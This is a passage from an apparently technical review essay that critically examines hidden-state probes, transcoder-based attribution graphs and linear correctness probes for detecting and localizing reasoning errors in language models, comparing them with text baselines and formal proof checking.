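The probe can save computation. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the same model on MATH as soon as the probe's score passed 0.85, it wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%.

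They didn't compare the probe with a text baseline. If a trace reaches x = 2 by two different routes, anyone reading it would guess that 2 is right, and the hidden state at the end of the second route may reflect the same agreement. Their results show that a probe can predict whether an answer is correct, but not that it needs the model's internal states to do so.

### Three kinds of wrong trace

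In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) supply the missing baseline and also ask whether a probe can identify how and where a trace went wrong.

They divide a trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. A prefix is the problem together with the first t steps, and its continuation value V_t is the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. To estimate it, they let the model continue from the same prefix K times and count the successes:

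estimate of V_t = (continuations with a correct final answer) / K.

These repeated continuations are called Monte Carlo rollouts. A prefix is recoverable if a correct answer remains reachable from it. Because a trace can look hopeless for a while and then recover, Subhnil and colleagues work with the best value at the current step or any later one,

V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T),

where T is the last step. They treat the trace as lost once V*_t is 0.1 or less.

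One of their examples is a trace that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong branch. With eight rollouts per prefix and the sign error in step 3, the counts might look like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of V_t | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V*_t | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

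Step 0 is the bare problem. V* first drops to 0.1 or below at step 3, so step 3 is the failing step. If one of the eight rollouts from step 4 corrected the sign error, V* would be 0.125 at steps 3 and 4, and the failing step would move to step 5, although the mistake would still be in step 3.

The definition gives three kinds of wrong trace:

- In a **capability gap**, V* is at or below 0.1 from the start. No point in the trace gave the model a reasonable chance.
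- In a **near miss**, V* stays above 0.1 to the end. Even from the last prefix, more than one continuation in ten reaches the right answer, but this trace didn't.
- In a **derailed trace**, which Subhnil and colleagues call a PIT, V* starts above 0.1 and drops partway through. One step turns a recoverable trace into an unrecoverable one.

They generated 144,000 traces with each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About 17% of the 8B model's traces ended in a wrong answer. Of these, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were derailed and 9% were near misses. The rollouts started from steps 0, 1 and 2 and every second step after that, usually with eight continuations from each step and sometimes sixteen.

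The categories depend on this procedure. "Capability gap" means only that the sampled continuations failed. Each continuation stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces had a budget of about 16,000, so a problem that takes the model 8,000 tokens to solve from scratch could count as a capability gap.

### Does the probe beat the text?

Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the final answer is right. The probe is a small transformer with about 16 million parameters, larger than a linear probe, and it reads the hidden states of two layers at one token per step. On unseen problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

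The text baseline uses eleven simple features of the written trace, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences the trace has. A classifier made of many small decision trees makes a prediction from these features. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

Before the evaluation, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe must beat its strongest baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The confidence probe led by about 0.035 for each model, which is too consistent to be luck but short of their margin. The choice of baseline decided the outcome, because the probe would have easily passed against a plain logistic regression on the same eleven features, which reached only 0.755 and 0.738. When other studies report a probe's advantage over a weak text baseline, or over none, that advantage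 may therefore be due to the weak or missing baseline.

*Beyond the Trace* (2026) finds a wider gap between an internal readout and a text model built in the same way. At the 120-billion-parameter scale, the readout predicted success with AUROCs of 0.794, 0.761 and 0.865, compared with 0.585, 0.613 and 0.722 for the text model. Both methods discard token order, which makes the comparison fair but prevents the text model from using information such as the position of the final answer.

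*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads the hidden states only 48 tokens into a response, before the model has stated any answer. The probe scored 0.758, while a set of surface features scored 0.515, close to chance. Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper concludes that hidden states don't beat every way of reading the visible text.

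A model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with both the text and the model could recompute them, and no experiment could show that they contain something absent from the text in the strictest sense. A probe can still be useful if it extracts the information more efficiently or reliably than a reader of the text does, but on Subhnil and colleagues' data its advantage over eleven crude counts is small.

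### The errors that look correct

An AUROC of 0.81 is compatible with letting most errors through. Subhnil and colleagues count a wrong trace as missed if the probe, at the final step, gives it a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct:

| Kind of wrong trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Derailed | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

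The probe misses about 78% of the 8B model's wrong traces, even though its probabilities are accurate on average. About 83% of the traces are correct, so a probe that had learned nothing and output 0.83 every time would also be accurate on average, but it would miss every error. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also reject more correct traces.

The differences between the rows are more informative, since they don't come from the cutoff alone. In the 8B model, a randomly chosen derailed trace scores higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best value at the start, the miss rate was still 12.5 percentage points higher for derailed traces. In the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

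One possible explanation is that the probe detects how settled the model is on its answer. In a near miss, the model could still reach either a right or a wrong answer at the end. In a derailed trace, nearly every continuation leads to a wrong answer, perhaps the same one. Settled answers are usually right in these data, so a probe trained on final answers would learn to score them highly, including the wrong ones. Subhnil and colleagues don't test this. If this explanation is right, a false lemma that the model accepts and builds on consistently would be among the errors most likely to pass when the probe is used to check proofs.

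The hidden states can also support the opposite ranking. A second probe read the same states but was trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces. In the 8B model, it scored a derailed trace above a near miss only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues caution that the two probes also differ in how they attend to the steps and how long they were trained, so the different labels may not explain the whole reversal. Part of the reversal is nearly automatic because a near miss, by definition, has a higher success rate than a derailed trace at the last prefix.

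Their best result for internal states comes from a classifier that separates capability gaps from derailed traces. The classifier uses features from a transcoder instead of reading the hidden states directly. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately. A transcoder is another network that imitates this block using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each problem, the classifier takes one wrong trace, adds up each feature's activity over the whole trace and records which totals are unusually high.

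In the 8B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.721. The strongest of twelve baselines, which drew on the question, its difficulty, the text and length of the traces, and the model's token probabilities, reached 0.666. The probe's lead of 0.055 met the required margin of 0.05, but its lead of 0.049 in the 4B model just missed it. When Subhnil and colleagues removed problems with doubtful labels, the lead grew to 0.083 in the 8B model and 0.065 in the 4B model, mainly because the baselines got worse.

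The same method applied to the raw hidden states scored 0.646 in the 8B model, below the baseline. The transcoder features must make something easier to extract, though Subhnil and colleagues suspect that part of the gain comes from having forty times as many features as hidden-state dimensions. The classifier could help decide whether a failed problem is worth another attempt, but it can't replace a checker, because someone must first know that the trace is wrong.

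### A rule that looks only at length

A proof checker also reports where a proof fails. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe could locate the failing step in derailed traces. They counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the actual failure. Each step is at least 400 tokens long, so this window spans roughly 2,000 tokens or more, and even a hit locates the failure far less precisely than a Lean error message does.

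Failing steps tend to come late. In the 8B model, the median failing step is three-quarters of the way through the trace. The baseline is therefore a rule that estimates the position of the failing step by multiplying the length of the trace by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is 0.75 and the steps run from 0 to 20, the rule picks step 15 regardless of what the trace contains.

In the 4B model, this rule located the failing step in 46.9% of 2,289 traces from unseen problems. A probe trained specifically for this task averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. On a separate set of 818 traces, the probe scored below the rule in all five runs (42.9% compared with 44.6%). For the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

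On about a third of the traces, either the probe or the length rule found the failing step, but not both. Each did so about equally often, so the probe isn't just a worse version of the rule. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting and by 1.7 points under the other, though the 1.7-point lead could have been due to chance. The hidden states probably carry some information about where a trace fails, but these probes recover little of it.

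A programming error, one of two faults in the data, may hide a better result. The hidden states came from positions up to 512 tokens earlier than intended, and for about half the traces the state recorded for the final step belongs to an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues disclose the error but didn't rerun the experiments. The other probes used the same states, so the detection AUROC of 0.81 may be too low as well.

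The second fault, which they consider more important, is noise in the rollouts. They labelled 815 of the 818 derailed traces twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and 84 of them received a different failure type each time. A probe can't agree with such labels perfectly, and nobody knows the highest possible score. All the results also come from one family of fairly small models working on mathematics.

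Rollouts locate the failing step much better. A search that tests every second step and then narrows down the interval came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, although the search used the same rollouts that had defined the correct step. It needed rollouts from an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace, or dozens of extra continuations. It also needs the correct final answer to tell which continuations succeed, so it cannot be used on the reasoning for which a monitor would have to replace a checker.

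### Answer correctness, recoverability and validity

The failing step in these experiments is the point where the model stops being able to recover. It need not be the step that contains the mistake. Three different labels are in play, and they can disagree about the same step:

| Step | Final answer | Recoverable afterwards | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign error that the model later corrects | Right | Yes | No |
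| A sign error that every continuation builds on | Wrong | No | No |
| A sound step towards a method the model can't carry out | Wrong | No | Yes |
| A sound step before a later slip | Wrong | Yes | Yes |

A proof checker supplies the last column, at least up to the first error.

A probe trained on final answers learns something else, and a short calculation shows what. Suppose that, of all the traces that pass through a hidden state h, a fraction q end with a right answer. If the probe outputs g for this state, its average loss is

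−q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g).

The derivative with respect to g is −q/g + (1 − q)/(1 − g), which is zero when g = q. The best possible probe therefore outputs the share of such traces that end in a correct answer. If the model usually corrects its sign errors, a state containing a new sign error should get a high score. Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version of this result for probes that read all the steps so far.

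The same problem may explain a finding in *HSRM* (2026), which uses hidden states to score a model's solutions. Using states from the whole reasoning trace worked less well than using only those from the answer written after it. *HSRM* suggests that a state in the middle of a trace may reflect a passing doubt or a mistake the model later corrects, and so reveal little about the final answer. Such a state could help judge individual steps, but training on the final answer would lead the probe to give it little weight.

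Rollout labels tell us more about individual steps than final-answer labels do, but they don't establish that a step is valid. They depend on which model continues the solution, since a stronger model can reach the right answer from a prefix where a weaker one fails. *SCAN* (2025) makes this criticism of process reward models, which score each step of a solution, when they are trained on rollout labels. A continuation can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, and the rollout then counts as a success.

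*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on three sources of labels, using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The models trained on human step labels did best, with the smallest dataset. Those trained on labels from a language model acting as judge came second, and those trained on rollout labels came last despite having the most data.

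*Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous journal submission, isolates the effect of the label on a hidden-state probe, which none of these experiments does. It uses short arithmetic and logic exercises in which a program can check every step. Changing one input can make a step invalid without changing its wording. For example, "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10" is correct if u1 is 6 and x2 is 4, but wrong if x2 becomes 5. Some steps don't affect the final answer, so a trace can contain an invalid step and still end correctly.

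Two linear probes used the same Qwen3-4B hidden states. One learned to predict whether a trace ends correctly, and the other whether a step is valid. Both were scored on how well they separated valid steps from invalid ones among traces with the same outcome, so neither could succeed just by predicting the final answer. On logic, the validity probe had an average AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.697 for the outcome probe. On arithmetic, the scores were 0.730 and 0.679. These figures come from a single training run on artificial exercises, but they are direct evidence that the choice of label matters, especially on logic.

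Proofs can't be graded by their final answers, because every attempt to prove a given theorem ends with the same conclusion. The attempts differ only in whether their steps support it. A probe trained on numerical answers could still be useful if whatever it detects also accompanies valid proofs, but its accuracy on those answers would not show whether it does.

In the same study, the validity probe was better than the outcome probe at finding the first invalid step in logic (96.1% compared with 83.1%) but worse in arithmetic (62.6% compared with 66.9%). When the arithmetic steps used wording absent from training, the validity probe's accuracy fell to 43.8%, while the outcome probe's barely changed, at 67.1%. The validity probe's AUROC dropped much less, from 0.730 to 0.691, so it could still rank the steps almost as well as before. Its accuracy probably fell because the experimenters had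 set its threshold using the wording seen in training.

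## Error signatures in the computation graph of logic and arithmetic steps

A probe scores a step without showing what went wrong in the computation behind it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) try to judge each step from a map of that computation, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). They also train it on exercises that a program can check and test it on word problems, which is a small version of the proposal to replace formal proof checkers with internal-state monitors.

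### One arithmetic step, from text to verdict

Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14. Its second step was "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98". The multiplication is right, but the model should have added 7 to 14 first, so its final answer was 105 instead of 147.

To trace the computation behind such a step, CRV replaces the MLP block in every layer with a transcoder, the kind of network that Subhnil and colleagues used to classify failed traces. For an input x, the transcoder computes

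MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where f_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is the list of numbers that the feature adds to the hidden state, and b is constant. Each of Zhao's transcoders has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active ones for any token. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as multiplication.

Suppose one feature is active, with f = 2 and d = (0.5, −1), and b is zero. The transcoder's output is then (1, −2). If the real MLP's output is (1.1, −1.7), the difference is (0.1, 0.3). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how these methods add this difference back as an error term so that the totals still match the original model.

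The next stage is the attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each link has a weight for how much one node contributes to another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes freezing the model's remaining nonlinear parts at the values they took on this text. The rest is then linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. If a later feature responds to the hidden state with weights (1, −0.5), and nothing in between alters the signal, the feature in the example contributes 2 × (0.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5)) = 2 to the later feature's input.

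CRV builds one graph per step, at the step's last token, and keeps the nodes and links that account for about 80% of the influence on the next token. The classifier doesn't see this graph, only a list of statistics computed mostly from it:

- overall figures, such as the number of features left and the model's uncertainty about the next token;
- the activity and influence of the nodes, and how many features are active in each layer;
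- the shape of the graph, such as its density, its hubs and the shortest path from the input to the output.

Density is the number of links divided by the number possible, so a graph with 4 nodes and 3 directed links has a density of 3/12, or 0.25. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct earlier trees' mistakes, and outputs an error score. It flagged the step above mainly because a feature in a late layer was unusually active. Zhao and colleagues traced this to feature 91814 in the last layer, which they associate with multiplication.

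The graph explains which token the model will write after the step, not whether the step is valid. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that the same kind of graph can explain a probe's score. Researchers could build such a graph for a validity probe to see what its score depends on, but CRV doesn't do this.

### Where the labels came from

For the Boolean and arithmetic exercises, Zhao and colleagues generated expressions with 3 to 10 operators and labelled each step in two ways. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the step given the correct final value. They also asked the original model to write out the expression remaining after the step, and a program evaluated it. In the example, 98 + 7 would remain, which equals 105 rather than 147, so the step is wrong. They kept a step only if both methods agreed, and they discarded everything after the first wrong step because a correct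 calculation based on a wrong number has no clear label.

This procedure gives clean labels but loses most of the errors. The accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report imply that the model got about 9,250 of 40,000 arithmetic expressions wrong. Each wrong solution must contain a wrong step, yet only about 1,900 wrong steps remain in the data. In the Boolean data, about 250 remain from roughly 3,900 wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter tends to remove ambiguous errors, so CRV's scores on these exercises measure its performance on the clearer errors.

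The word problems come from the GSM8K test set, where no program could check the steps, so the only labels are the judge's. The model answered 319 of the 1,319 problems incorrectly, but the data contain about 577 wrong steps, with at most one per solution, so at least 258 of them are in solutions that reached the right answer. Either the model recovered from its mistakes or the judge marked correct steps as wrong. When the researchers labelled about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the judge agreed with them on 84.1%, and they agreed with each other on 87.3%. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error.

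### How well the graph detects errors

The table gives the AUROC for each method. The strongest baseline on Boolean steps is the top token's probability. On the other two kinds of steps, it is "energy", a number computed from the model's scores for all possible next tokens.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| CRV, with the graph taken before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
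| Strongest baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

CRV beats every baseline, but none of them takes the text of the step as input. Zhao and colleagues call some of them "black-box", meaning they use only the model's output probabilities. A text baseline would be especially informative because the GSM8K labels come from a model that was given only text. On arithmetic, a short program that evaluates the written expression could find most errors.

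The hidden-state probes are suspiciously weak. They average the hidden states over the whole step, and on Boolean and GSM8K steps the layer that worked best was layer 0, the token embeddings. At that layer the model has not yet computed anything, so the average records little beyond which tokens occur in the step. On two of the three datasets, then, the supposed test of internal states was close to a word count. *Outcome Is Not Verification* reached 0.730 with a linear validity probe on its own arithmetic exercises, so the gap between 0.542 and 0.925 probably overstates what the graph adds. (Zhao and colleagues also tried a probe on the last token alone, which did slightly worse than the average.)

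In the second row of the table, CRV takes the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model has written the step in question. This graph still predicts arithmetic errors with an AUROC of 0.860, and on GSM8K it does as well as the graph taken afterwards. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea of checking a step, because the graph can't contain evidence of a mistake in text that doesn't exist yet. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how likely the model is to go wrong at this point. Expression size doesn't account for all of it, since CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared only expressions with the same number of operators. They report no baseline based on a step's length or position.

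The shape of the graph also matters less than the phrase "structural fingerprint" suggests. When Zhao and colleagues removed the shape statistics, the arithmetic AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell further, to 0.883, when they removed the node statistics instead, and to 0.896 when they removed the overall figures.

Even with a score of 0.925, CRV is far from a proof checker, because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37.1% of the correct ones. About 120 of every 10,000 steps are wrong, so it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, and only 3% of its flags would point to a real error.

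### Training on one domain and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues then applied each classifier, unchanged, to the other two datasets. The table shows the AUROC, followed in brackets by the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when it catches 95% of the errors:

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 (79.2%) | 0.696 (72.9%) | 0.444 (95.7%) |
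| Arithmetic | 0.616 (87.6%) | 0.925 (37.1%) | 0.570 (94.4%) |
| GSM8K | 0.458 (97.3%) | 0.551 (91.9%) | 0.702 (79.6%) |
| All three | 0.652 (80.2%) | 0.905 (44.2%) | 0.706 (80.2%) |
| None (strongest baseline) | 0.588 (95.2%) | 0.765 (73.9%) | 0.626 (86.3%) |

The classifiers transfer to some extent between Boolean and arithmetic exercises, since both have the model simplify a nested expression from the inside out. They transfer almost not at all to word problems. The Boolean classifier scores 0.444 on GSM8K, so it tends to give correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. The GSM8K classifier scores 0.458 on the Boolean test set, which is compatible with chance because that set has only about 50 wrong steps.

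The arithmetic classifier's 0.570 on GSM8K is the most important result for the substitution proposal. GSM8K solutions are mostly arithmetic written out in sentences. The classifier was trained on steps that a program could verify, and it lost most of its accuracy when the same sort of calculation appeared in prose. It also did worse than the energy baseline, which needs no training. The gap between Lean and an informal research proof is surely larger, because the notation, the size of the steps and the kinds of mistakes all differ. I expect a CRV classifier trained on Lean steps would need new labels before anyone could rely on it for prose.

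Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave distinct patterns in the computation, but the classifier may also have contributed to their result. Decision trees split on absolute values, such as "more than 900 active features", and every step of a word problem may fall on the same side of such a split. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether transfer improves with a simpler classifier or with statistics rescaled for each dataset, so the errors may have more in common across tasks than the table suggests.

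The classifier trained on all three datasets does well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its training data included labelled examples from both. Other researchers have found similar signatures in labelled data. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset from models that retrieve documents, and finds that the correct answers have deeper graphs with more evenly spread influence. *CodeCircuit* (2026) extracts much the same statistics from lines of generated code, where tests can supply the labels.

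### Correcting a step by changing one feature

A statistic can predict errors without being related to their cause, so Zhao and colleagues tested for a causal link. They reran the model up to the faulty step above and forced feature 91814 to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, multiplied by 7 in the next step and got 147.

In Zhao and colleagues' other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It correctly reduced the part in brackets to 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. The classifier flagged this step, and its statistics suggested that the multiplication signal was too weak. After they strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and got −41.

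The causal evidence consists of these two arithmetic cases. The paper doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many failed, and it doesn't compare the results with changes to randomly chosen features. The cases do show that changing a single feature could change which operation the model wrote at these two points.

The two corrections don't show that the classifier's statistics measure the cause of errors in general. One suppressed multiplication and the other strengthened it, so neither high nor low activity in a multiplication feature marks a mistake by itself. Someone had to work out which operation the model should have chosen. Feature 91814 is also in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the next word. Setting it to zero may have only made "Multiply" less likely, leaving "Add" as the obvious alternative.

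*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" after proposing the answer 70. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote backtracking words. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer and no added features that performed verification. A model can apparently backtrack without any visible check of the answer it abandons.

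A larger test would apply one fixed rule to every flagged step, then count the errors it corrects and the sound steps it breaks.

### What the graph method costs

CRV requires full access to the model's weights and activations, so it can't work on a model available only through an API. It also needs transcoders trained for each model. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 10 billion tokens with 32 Nvidia H200 processors. Based on the sizes they report, the 32 transcoders contain about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model itself.

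Each step then needs its own graph, with up to 4,096 feature nodes. The software traces the influences on these nodes in batches of 16, so a full graph can take up to 256 backward passes through the model. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum of a hidden state that the model has already computed. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation, and they describe it as a scientific instrument unsuited to routine verification.

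Other studies face similar limits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* caps its graphs at 7,500 feature nodes, partly because larger ones fit poorly in memory. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports cutting the time per graph from several hours to several minutes, though its graphs also trace the attention components behind each link. An informal proof with hundreds of steps would still be slow to check at that speed.

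### Provability inside small transformers

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, avoid the labelling problems by using a logic solver. Their logic problems consist of facts and rules such as "A and B imply C", known as Horn clauses. Given the fact A and the rules "A implies B" and "A and B imply C", the solver derives B in the first round and C in the second, so C has depth 2. It continues until nothing new follows, which determines exactly which propositions are provable.

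Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch to decide whether a given proposition is provable. The models learned to answer both directly and after writing out the solver's derivation. The training problems had up to 30 propositions and a depth of at most 6. On problems of the same size but a different structure, direct accuracy rose from 85.7% with 8 layers to 99.3% with 24 and 100.0% with 128. At depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer model scored 93.2% directly and 98.3% when it wrote out the derivation.

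To see how the models reached their answers, Vompa and Tammet used a probe that needs no training on labels. It first rotates the hidden states H of a layer to line up with those of the final layer, using the rotation R that minimizes

‖HR − H_final‖.

The probe then applies the weights that the model uses to output "provable" or "unprovable". Vompa and Tammet ran the probe on every token and compared the results with the solver's verdicts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of provable propositions it finds with the share of its "provable" verdicts that are correct, was higher for deeper models. The deeper models therefore represented whether intermediate propositions were provable, even though they were asked only about the query. The researchers fitted the rotation on training problems and tested the probe on problems with a different structure, so it transferred without new labels,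 although the notation stayed the same.

Exact labels did not rule out shortcuts. In the original training data, the number of times the query appeared had a correlation of 0.431 with whether it was provable, so a model could have beaten chance by counting appearances. Vompa and Tammet reduced the correlation to 0.078 by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. In Noël's Lean data, authorship was a similar clue.

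Their 8-layer model also seems to use more than one method. When every rule had a single premise, the answer became readable after roughly log₂(depth) layers, which suggests that the model merges "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C". With three premises per rule, the answer took at least as many layers as the depth to become readable, which fits step-by-step derivation. A model that merges rules doesn't have to mark B as provable, so a monitor that requires B to be marked could reject sound reasoning. Signatures could differ between domains in this way, and here the difference appears within a single small model.

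With small models like these, researchers can control the training data and label every intermediate proposition, which nobody can do for a large language model's training. Experiments on them can show that a transformer is able to represent provability in a form that a simple probe can read, but not that a general-purpose model does so when it reads mathematical prose. Vompa and Tammet trained their models to decide provability, and the input marked each token as a fact, a premise or a conclusion, so the models had no language to interpret.

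In their tests of existing models with about 30 billion parameters, the models fell to chance on the differently structured problems at depth 2 and beyond when asked to answer directly, while Qwen3 exceeded 90% when it could write out its reasoning. If a model hasn't worked out whether a conclusion follows, its hidden states probably don't contain an answer for a probe to read.

A proof checker tests whether a given proof is valid, but even a perfect provability probe would test only whether the theorem can be proved. The probe would therefore accept the faulty proof of Euclid's theorem that DeDeo and Duede discuss.

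## Correctness probes moved from one task to another

The error classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on arithmetic exercises did poorly on word problems, but its decision trees may have caused part of the failure. Linear probes allow a cleaner test of transfer because each probe is a single direction in the hidden states. Researchers can fit a probe on one task, apply it unchanged to a second, and measure the angle between it and a probe fitted on the second task.

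A probe's score on a new task is hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on that task. Suppose a probe trained on task A has an AUROC of 0.57 on task B. If a probe trained on B does no better, a linear probe can extract little about B from the hidden states, and the low score isn't a failure of transfer. If the probe trained on B scores 0.82, the hidden states do contain the information, and the probe trained on A didn't detect it.

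Those two scores come from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on true and false statements about where cities are. Each statement lists either two or five cities, depending on the task, and claims that a certain number of them are in a given country. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. Both tasks draw on the same kind of facts and use nearly the same words, but the model can check each city individually when there are two, while with five it has to keep a count.

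The B-trained probe may set too high a standard, because it can also learn cues that help only on B. If a model often gets questions about medieval history wrong, a probe trained on history questions can score well by recognising the medieval ones, and it might outscore a probe that detects only correctness.

### What the angle between two probes shows

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran the comparison on seven datasets. One language model answered the questions, and a second judged each answer against the reference answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict that verdict from the first model's hidden state at the end of its answer. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA mostly test factual recall, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K cover mathematics.

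Probes transferred well among the three recall datasets but poorly to or from the biology and mathematics datasets. Most other pairs of datasets also showed large losses in performance. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and two other small models behaved similarly.

To explain the pattern, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of the probes. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, their cosine similarity is

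cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖‖w_B‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 if the probes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

It's tempting to read a low cosine as proof that one probe can't do the other's job, but a two-dimensional example shows why this is a mistake. On task A, suppose every right answer gives the hidden state (1, 0) and every wrong answer gives (−1, 0). A simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones, so w_A = (2, 0). Here are three possible versions of task B:

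| Right answers on B | Wrong answers on B | w_B | Cosine with w_A | AUROC of A's probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (0, −5) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 5) | (−1, −5) | (2, 10) | 0.20 | 1 |
| (−1, 5) | (1, −5) | (−2, 10) | −0.20 | 0 |

The directions are far apart in all three versions, but A's probe is useless on the first, perfect on the second and exactly backwards on the third. Real hidden states are noisy, so a small overlap between the directions usually brings partial success. The degree of success depends on the spread of the data as well as the angle between the directions.

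Azizian and colleagues' figures fit this. Most of their probe pairs have cosines below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transfer well, is above 0.7. Across all pairs, the cosine has a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe does relative to one trained on the target dataset, so it accounts for about a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). They say the difference in direction causes the losses, but a correlation can't establish that. The reported p-value, 0.000038, also overstates the evidence. It matches a calculation that treats the 42 ordered pairs of datasets as independent, but a cosine is the same in both directions, and all the points come from seven probes.

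"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosines of up to 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of this model's hidden states usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. Hidden states vary more along some directions than others, so chance could produce more overlap than this, but a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 probably means the two probes have something in common.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which are penalized for every nonzero weight and so rely on few entries of the hidden state. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of these entries. This is limited evidence that the probes detect different things. When several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, so two probes can use different entries even if they detect the same thing.

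### A trivia probe on sums and word problems

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a large set of trivia questions and tested them on five other tasks. Each probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so it predicts whether the model will succeed and can't check reasoning. Its direction is the difference between the two averages, as in the example above. For comparison, they trained a text baseline on numerical summaries of the same trivia questions, produced by a separate OpenAI model.

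The table gives the range over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

| Test task | AUROC, trivia probe | AUROC, text baseline | Accuracy, trivia probe | Accuracy, probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 50–80% | 71–81% |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 51–64% | 65–79% |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 51–61% | 64–78% |
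| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 52–85% | 83–96% |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 50% | 65–67% |

(The accuracies presumably give right and wrong answers equal weight. Otherwise, always predicting "wrong" on GSM8K would score 89% for the weakest model.)

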